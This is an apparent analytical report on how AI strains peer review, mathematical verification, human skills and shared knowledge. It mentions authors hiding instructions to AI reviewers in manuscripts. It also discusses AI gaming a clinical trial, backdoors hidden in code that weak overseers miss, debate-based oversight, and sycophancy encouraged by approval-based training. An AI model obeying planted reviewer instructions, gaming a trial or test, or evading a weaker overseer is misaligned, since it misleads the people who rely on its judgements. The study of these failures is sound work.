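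Authors can also game an AI reviewer. Some have put instructions for a favourable review in their manuscripts, hidden from human readers. Others could run a paper through an AI reviewer repeatedly, rewording it until the score rises. Wang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which such methods improved an AI's verdict without better evidence.

In the screening example, an AI filter helps much less if authors learn to game it. Suppose the filter reads the 300 submissions first and passes 90% of the 30 good ones and 40% of the 270 bad ones. Human reviewers then read 135 submissions instead of 300, and half of what they accept is good, up from 31%, but three good submissions never reach them. If authors learn to game the filter so that it passes 80% of bad work, reviewers have to read 243 submissions, and only a third of what they accept is good. Even the better result assumes that the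 AI and the human reviewers make different mistakes.

### Fees, caps and identity checks

Several institutions have made submitting harder instead of reviewing faster. Since October 2025 arXiv's computer-science section has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. Since January 2026 a university email address has no longer been enough for first-time submitters to arXiv, who must either be authors of earlier papers on the site or have an established author's endorsement. The US National Institutes of Health limits each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one submitted more than 40 in a single round.

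| Control | What it reduces | How people get round it | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Submissions with little chance of success | An employer or paper mill pays | High for students and people in poorer countries |
| Cap per person | Mass submission under one name | They add more names or accounts | Low for anyone with only one or two items |
| Identity check | Invented or duplicate submitters | They borrow or buy real identities | Loss of anonymity, and exclusion of people without documents |
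| Endorsement | Submissions from unknown people | Friends endorse one another | High for people without contacts in the field |

A submission fee refunded on acceptance can separate good work from bad better than a flat fee. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author, and reviewers pass 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Submitting is then worth $800 on average for a good paper and $200 for a bad one. If the refundable fee is $300, a bad paper costs its author $240 in fees on average, which is more than the expected gain, so the author should not submit it. A good paper costs its author only $60 on average, though the author still needs $300 upfront. Achim likewise finds, in a simplified version of his model with two types of researcher, that fees tied to a project's scope can remove the distortion entirely when production is cheap enough.

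A cap on applications per person works well against someone who submits 40, but it needs an identity check to stop that person from returning under another name. Neither measure helps when thousands of real citizens each send an agency one letter drafted by a chatbot. For that case, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest having people vote on short statements instead of writing letters, or consulting a randomly selected panel of citizens.

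Endorsement seems the most dangerous control for newcomers, because reputation already counts for so much. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a change was merged. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on polished prose may turn to an author's name and university instead. An institution that introduces any of these controls should count how many good submissions from first-time authors it loses, as well as how many bad submissions it avoids.

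### Verdict on novelty

Everyone interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (2026) described peer review as strained long before generative AI, and fake comments flooded a consultation in 2017 without it. The threat at *Organization Science* counts as amplified rather than new, because more editors and early rejections still keep weak work out. Invented legal citations are also an amplified threat, as long as judges have time to look them up.

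In two cases, a method of review has stopped working. Curl's paid programme failed when fewer than one report in 20 described a real flaw. Polished prose no longer helps editors pick out the better AI-assisted manuscripts, and may even mislead them. Human review may also have failed at the company that He and colleagues studied, where nearly a third of changes now bypass it, but nobody has yet measured how many faults get through as a result. Public consultations can't be judged yet because figures on backlogs and reading time are missing.

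## Checking results that few people can follow

Extra reviewers help with a backlog only if they can follow what they are reviewing. AI systems now write proofs, analyses and programs that even specialists struggle to read. For any such result, an assessor should ask three separate questions: whether it is correct, whether it means what people think it means, and whether anyone understands why it holds. Mathematics is the best place to start, because a computer can check the correctness of a proof almost by itself.

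### What a proof assistant checks

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and included extensive computer calculations. Referees at a leading journal spent years checking it but could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, and his team finished in 2014.

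The program that does such checking is called a proof assistant. The best known today is Lean, which works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, using definitions from a shared library.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the same language.
3. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms.
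4. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Lean checks the steps of a proof the same way whoever wrote them. A proof can still contain an extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing step, but Lean can list these on request. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one, which is harder.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, might type "even prime" instead of "even number". Lean would accept a very short proof, because there are no even primes above 2, but the original problem would still be unsolved. A milder mismatch occurred in November 2025, when an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a listed open problem of Paul Erdős. The proof was sound, but the problem as listed was easier than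 a version in an earlier paper, and that version remained open.

Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof, but it still requires someone who knows the subject. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries of definitions.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

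The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

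NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct because the Lean code compiled. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted the solution when OpenAI announced it. Its rules require a solution to be published and then to gain general acceptance over two years.

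Readers need to look more closely to tell whether the result means what people think it does. Under the official problem statement, a breakdown counts even if a smooth outside force is stirring the fluid. Anyone who wants to know what a fluid does without such a force should therefore check which case the Lean statement covers.

James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper's 166 pages, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it does not separate the important parts from the routine ones. This matters in practice because engineers already use the equations every day, and understanding how the flow breaks down might help them model turbulence more than just knowing that it can.

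### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In its next large release, on 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

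OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If the audit did find them, it is unclear why OpenAI didn't finish the audit before publishing.

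Experts haven't read all 722 manuscripts, so three withdrawals don't establish a very low error rate. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. At the overall verification rate of 42%, about three of those seven alone should have had Lean proofs, so coverage may vary a lot between fields.

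Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model received roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose it solved 350 of them and wrongly claimed success on 1% of the other 3,650. About 37 of its 387 claims, nearly one in ten, would then be false.

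The October 2026 essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes many of the claimed AI results as correct. But when OpenAI released the results, IBTimes Australia reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release, had not endorsed the findings either.

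Unclear writing makes checking slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

### Tao's case for explanation

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had described this difficulty in July. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), his essay for the International Congress of Mathematicians, he starts by assuming that AI will soon succeed at a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and asks what mathematicians should then aim for. He first considers "as many solved problems as possible" and finds this answer inadequate. AI has sped up the production and verification of proofs, but its record in explaining them is "decidedly mixed".

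Tao thinks a verified result still has to be explained, then accepted and used by other mathematicians. Eventually it may enter the textbooks, which is where engineers and physicists look. In Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he warns of 100,000-line proofs that nobody understands, perhaps not even the people who wrote the prompts. He says a proof must come with an explanation that other mathematicians can follow.

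One way to enforce such a rule is to question the author in person. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller reports that Tao and other mathematicians want stronger oral defences in mathematical training. A polished manuscript no longer proves that its author understands it, but half an hour of questions at a blackboard still reveals a good deal about whether they do. But each defence takes up the time of the same few specialists.

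Tao spoke more sharply in his "Math 2.0" lecture at Caltech, three days after the October release. He said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone now harms the long-term health of mathematics.

The First Proof tests show how much expert work it can take to check even a small batch of AI proofs. In the first round, in February 2026, mathematicians posted ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. In the organisers' trials, the best public models solved two. Outside groups working with public models raised the total to three, while Google and OpenAI solved eight at least partially. Experts soon questioned several solutions that had looked credible. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

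The second round admitted only publicly available systems, including ChatGPT-5.5 Pro. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that peak performance was still improving, but that the models also produced large amounts of garbage that people had to sift through. The C– is weak evidence about the unreleased model behind the October manuscripts.

### Are correct answers enough?

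At Caltech, Tao also described an imaginary cancer treatment designed by AI. It has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually precedes approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. How comfortable would people be taking it?

In *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, the oncologist Prasad is entirely comfortable with using a drug that nobody fully understands. Doctors already prescribe cancer drugs whose workings they cannot fully explain, and surgeons operate on patients under anaesthetics that are not fully understood either. Prasad argues that patients will want the drug if the trial shows a benefit.

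But a useless drug can also pass a trial, as Prasad explains in *Can AI ‘hack’ a cancer clinical trial*. Suppose cancer grows in 40 of 100 patients on the drug and in 40 of 100 without it. The drug is so toxic that 20 of the 40 treated patients whose cancer grows miss their scan. If the analysis leaves them out, doctors record growth in 20 of 80 treated patients, or 25%, against 40% in the other group. Every calculation is correct, but the result wrongly suggests that the drug slows the cancer. Prasad adds that people can rig trials this way without AI, and that most cancer patients would still accept the risk.

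Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, thinks people who defend understanding lose this argument when they treat understanding as a state of mind, separate from the result. She is more concerned with accountability, meaning that somebody can say what a claim rests on and answer when others challenge it. On her reading, Tao's example is about the possibility that the AI passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If the people who wrote a paper cannot explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail.

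Prasad is probably right about a dying patient who has to choose today. A hospital that will use the drug for twenty years also needs to know, for example, what to do when a child needs it or an unexpected side effect appears. Hullman's argument is weakest for a theorem that has a Lean proof and a carefully read statement, because little could still be wrong. It is much stronger for trials, statistical analyses and any theorem that someone wants to adapt to a new case.

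People can also come to understand a proof later. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao has proposed libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs that people then refine. There is some precedent. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to formalise a proof of his that he found hard to hold in his head, and he later said that formalising it had taught him what made it work.

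### Fields without a proof checker

Collas (2026) considers mathematics uniquely placed among the sciences to check the claims of AI companies. In other sciences, even a correct idea can fail its early tests. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's sun-centred system, with its circular orbits, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. A checker that looked only at the predictions would have rejected the better theory.

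Research on AI itself has no equivalent of Lean either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

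Two cases are too few for a failure rate, and authors may prefer their own approach. But these judges had worked on the same questions themselves. An ordinary reviewer, given working code and a tidy write-up, would have found the work harder to reject. Judges with that experience may become scarcer if researchers stop doing this work by hand.

### When the system knows more than its judge

The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful to him mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. How can someone in his position judge the models' work on those tasks?

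Some results are easy to check. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. A research conclusion is harder to check because it may depend on hundreds of choices, any of which could be wrong. Researchers call the general problem "scalable oversight", and most of their proposals build on two ideas.

One way to check such results is to break the work into parts small enough for a person or a weaker model to check. This helps only if the checks are very reliable. If an argument has 100 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 37%. Some work also can't be fully checked in parts, since every part of a study can be sound while the study answers the wrong question.

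The second method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. If one of 100 steps is wrong and the judge can check only five at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. But if the opposing model knows which step is wrong, it can point it out, and she only has to check that one. The method fails when an argument is so tangled that neither model can find the flaw. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate designed for this case. They analyzed it mathematically but did not test it on real disputes.

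Tests of these ideas have had mixed results. Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in June 2025 that people judged disputed Covid-19 claims about 10% more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing only one. Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues used games to estimate how well a weaker model could oversee one that would beat it in about ten of eleven contests. The overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when it had to catch a backdoor hidden in code.

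Listeners in the 2026 persuasion trials could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, so a debate judge who cannot check the disputed step may reward the more persuasive debater.

### When AI can safely check AI

Using AI to check AI is circular when the only reason to trust the checker is the same kind of confidence the check was supposed to test. Suppose 80% of a model's proofs are correct, and an AI checker approves 90% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an approved proof is about 89% likely to be correct. Approval from a second, independent checker of the same quality would raise that to 94%. If the second checker has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the figure stays at 89%.

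AI models' blind spots probably overlap. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

When AI systems check AI-generated results, the circularity does no harm if an independent check decides which results are accepted. An AI system can write a Lean proof by any method, because Lean's kernel checks every step. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. If a model also writes that statement and no person reads it, the proof may be valid but prove something else.

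Reports of specific errors are also fairly safe, since a person can check the place the AI points to. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to search published AI papers and counted an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 they examined. A false alarm wastes some of their time, but a false approval can let a mistake into the literature unnoticed. Experts can estimate the rate of false approvals by planting known errors and counting how many the checker misses, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

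An AI's general verdict on a paper is much weaker evidence. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, and it labeled at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Until someone identifies a faulty step, we know only that the outputs of two OpenAI models conflict.

### Verdict on novelty

Mathematicians have dealt with proofs too long for anyone to check by hand since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. AI amplifies that problem, but proof assistants handle it well as long as experts read the formal statements. Manuscripts without formal proofs may be a threshold case, where the limit is the hours that the few specialists in each subject can spare. Nobody has compared those hours with the hours such manuscripts require.

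A result that no human expert can judge would be a new threat. Patients have always relied on doctors who know more than they do, but other doctors could catch a bad one. No human expert could provide that check on such a result. Current systems generally have not reached this point, since in Kirgis and colleagues' study the authors could still reject the agents' results. A warning sign would be if expert verdicts on AI work stopped predicting which results held up later.

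## Measuring whether people keep the skill to judge

The experts who rejected the AI agents' research had done similar work themselves, but people who hand such work to AI may lose, or never develop, the ability to judge it. Much of the evidence for this comes from surveys. In 2025, for example, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI in their jobs, and those who trusted it more reported thinking less critically. But people may just be thinking less about easy tasks, and a survey cannot show whether they could still think critically if they had to.

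### Three effects and how to detect them

A pharmacist might approve a wrong dose that a chatbot suggests but catch the same mistake on a handwritten prescription. Her judgment is worse while she uses AI, but she hasn't lost the skill. Studies often confuse the three effects in the table, although each needs its own test.

| Effect | Test that detects it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
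| People judge worse while using AI | Give them wrong advice on purpose and see whether they reject it | Whether they would judge well without AI |
| People get worse after using AI | Take the AI away and compare them with people who never had it, or with their own earlier results | Whether the loss lasts, unless someone tests them again later |
| People never acquire the skill | Assign learners at random to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it | Whether the slower group catches up |

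### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked each participant six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their language model almost always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question.

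In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%, so some people with AI must have missed questions they would have got right without it. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

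In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Those without AI declined to answer 41% of questions, while those with AI declined 8%. The paid participants with AI also consulted it less often than unpaid participants did, and got 16% right, compared with 11% for the unpaid group. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it.

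Copying the AI may have been reasonable, since participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Someone who believes the AI is right 90% of the time expects to earn 8 cents per question by copying it and nothing by declining. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people decline this rarely when the advice is usually right.

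A fairer test would mix right and wrong advice and measure how often people accept each. If a user accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that an answer is right. If she still accepts 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is about 3.2.

### Taking the AI away

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors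 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. If nothing else had changed, they would have missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every 100.

But the review points out that the study did not assign anyone at random, so the season, a different mix of patients or an existing trend could explain the drop. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

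A larger study from Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the initial share after adjusting for differences between patients.

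The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The software had not helped those doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The Polish centres were still using AI for other patients during the second period, and switching back and forth may have made the doctors less attentive without it. A trial that assigned centres at random and retested doctors months later could settle whether the loss is real and whether it lasts.

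Online experiments can assign people at random, though they cover much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning. In a fractions experiment with a final sample of 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In a reading experiment with 168 people, the figures were 76% and 89%. An earlier fractions experiment found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but participants had to solve a few problems to stay in the sample, and weaker participants with AI could do so by copying its answers.

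Participants who had used AI had probably practised less and become less patient, rather than forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for those who had not used AI. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. In the larger fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

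A study of brain activity received much more publicity, though its evidence was weaker. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while EEG caps recorded their brain activity. Activity in different brain regions was least connected in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

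Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided in the earlier sessions. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone objected that the unaided writers had practised the task for three sessions, while the ChatGPT users were trying it unaided for the first time. Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the sample size, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results. Lower brain activity is expected when ChatGPT writes most of an essay and is not a sign of damage.

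### Learning a skill with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz. It scored 4.15 points lower than the other group on a 27-point scale. That is a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

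Scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people who ask about concepts may learn faster anyway.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, so the trial shows how professionals learn a new tool, not how beginners learn to program. Keeping AI out of the comparison group was also hard. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers eventually relied on screen recordings to make sure nobody did.

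Other evidence shows that AI can improve learning when it is designed to do so. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version of it, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better while practising but scored 17% lower than the group without AI on a later exam that none of them could use AI for. The tutoring version, which had hints prepared by teachers and instructions not to give away answers, largely removed this harm. In a 2025 trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and usually in less time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they did not measure how much the students remembered later.

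Smaller studies have found similar results. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that a purpose-built learning system produced immediate gains 0.56 standard deviations larger than those from a plain assistant, but its lead over an AI instructed to act as a teacher could have been due to chance. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with detection software did better in their later procedures, though the study compared only six doctors.

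Employers and teachers often see only the finished work, which doesn't reveal how much its author learned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and checked who reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice but not those who use it instead. If so, supervised tests can still identify who has the skill, but they don't help the others acquire it.

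### Handing over personal decisions

People also ask chatbots to judge questions with no answer key, such as whether a partner is treating them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The study used an AI classifier to look for three ways a conversation might weaken a user's own judgement. In "reality distortion", the chatbot might confirm a baseless belief. In "value judgement distortion", it might tell the user what to care about or judge someone's character. In "action distortion", the user might send a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

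Roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. At these rates, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 4,800 with severe potential for value judgement distortion. Users rated conversations with distortion potential more favourably than others, so training on user approval may encourage them, as with sycophancy.

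These rates measure the potential for harm. A transcript rarely shows what the user did next or whether she would have followed a friend's advice just as readily, and it doesn't test whether she could have made the decision alone.

### Epistemia and more accurate models

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may keep her deposit. A search engine might show her a government page, a law firm's page and a forum post that disagree, so she has to decide which to trust. A chatbot gives her one fluent paragraph, and she can feel that she knows the answer without comparing sources.

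They argue that a language model predicts likely words without evaluating whether the resulting statements are true, and that making it larger adds fluency but not this evaluation. But a system can become more reliable regardless of how it works internally. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5, and the models were often right on all but the hardest question. The more reliably fluent wording indicates that an answer is true, the more reasonable it is to rely on that wording.

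Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, and a careful reader checks half the answers and catches every error among them. She ends up believing 100 wrong answers. If the model improves to 99% accuracy and she stops checking, she ends up believing only 10.

Accuracy does not remove the worry entirely. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers themselves give people less reason to understand a subject. This becomes harmful when conditions change. If a new tenancy law pushed the model's accuracy on deposits back to 80%, a reader who had stopped checking would accept 200 wrong answers out of 1,000, twice as many as before.

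Someone has to notice such failures, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervising AI requires the same expertise that relying on it may weaken. Epistemia is therefore a stronger objection to housing lawyers using an accurate chatbot than to tenants using it, because the lawyers would otherwise discover its mistakes.

### Calculators and search engines

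Earlier tools also took over mental work, often with little harm. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their paper-and-pencil skills, except in the fourth grade, where regular use seemed to hinder the skills of average pupils. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remembered less of the information they expected to find again on a computer, but better remembered where to find it.

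Most adults can safely forget their friends' phone numbers and how to do long division or find a square root by hand. The tools are reliable, people still decide what to calculate or whom to call, and they can notice a large error without the skill they lost. A shopper who adds up three items at about $20 each on a calculator and sees $600 knows she pressed a wrong key, even if she couldn't do the exact sum on paper.

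In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI differs from earlier tools, which took over narrower tasks, because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends. A person who relies on a chatbot to evaluate information may need the skill of evaluation to notice a bad answer. This is an argument, not an experimental result. People have also long relied on experts such as doctors to evaluate things for them, though the experts had to keep the skill.

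Aviation is a closer comparison than calculators. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still read instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. The study was small, but it suggests that people can keep the routine parts of a skill while losing some of the judgement. The remedy is regular practice without the automation, which US regulators had already urged airlines to provide.

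### Verdict on novelty

Worse judgement while using AI is an amplified threat, because people also trusted earlier automated systems too readily, and paying them for accuracy still makes them more careful. Loss of an existing skill, if it happens outside short experiments, is also an amplified threat, because pilots faced it before AI and practice without the tool still works. Yang and colleagues claim that AI enables offloading in a qualitatively different way. This is plausible for evaluation, but none of these studies compares AI with earlier tools closely enough to establish it.

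In professions where beginners learn by doing work that AI now does, so few may learn to judge the work unaided that the profession could reach a point where it has too few people to check the work and train their successors. An assessor could look for this by giving each year's new entrants the same supervised test without AI and comparing the number who pass with the number of reviewers the profession needs.

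## Measuring whether people still add to shared knowledge

People who keep their skills may still stop sharing what they learn. For example, a programmer who gets a fix from a chatbot may never post the problem. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this mathematically. They conclude that very accurate AI advice could, under certain conditions, eventually wipe out a community's general knowledge. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, earlier used "knowledge collapse" for a different process, in which people rely on AI output that clusters around the most typical views.

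### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

A doctor with a difficult case needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. In the model, the two are complements (each is worth more when she has the other), and context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself.

When a doctor studies a case, she learns about her patient, which benefits her directly. She also learns a little about the disease, which mostly benefits other doctors. Her own contribution to medicine is too small to affect her, so she decides how hard to study based only on the benefit to herself.

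When a doctor gets AI advice about a patient, she studies less and may still treat him better than before. But other doctors lose the small contribution her studying made to general medical knowledge. That knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. Doctors with less general knowledge benefit less from studying their patients, so they study even less.

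### The equations for effort and knowledge

The model measures knowledge as precision, which is higher when people's estimates are closer to the truth. Each person chooses the level of effort at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in. In plain notation:

v × P(X) × k × p(Y) = e^(α − 1), where Y = Y₀ + k × e + A

- X is the stock of general knowledge, and P(X) is the chance of getting the general part of a decision right.
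- Y is a person's knowledge of her own case. It consists of what she already knew (Y₀), what her effort e teaches her (k × e) and the accuracy of the AI's advice (A).
- p(Y) is how much a little more of that knowledge would improve her chance of getting her own case right. It shrinks as Y grows.
- v is the extra value of getting both parts right instead of only the general part, and α sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

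Better AI raises A, which lowers p(Y) and therefore effort. More general knowledge raises P(X), and effort rises with it.

The second equation gives the stock of general knowledge in the next period:

1 ÷ next X = 1 ÷ (X + c × n × e) + s

Here c is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, n is the number of people who pool what they learn, and s is how much the world changes in each period. Suppose the stock X is 1, s is 0.5 and people together contribute 1. Then 1 ÷ (1 + 1) + 0.5 = 1, so the stock stays at 1. If contributions halve, the stock falls to about 0.86 in the next period, and it would settle at about 0.78 if contributions stayed at that level. In the model, however, a smaller stock reduces effort, so contributions fall further.

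### When decline becomes collapse

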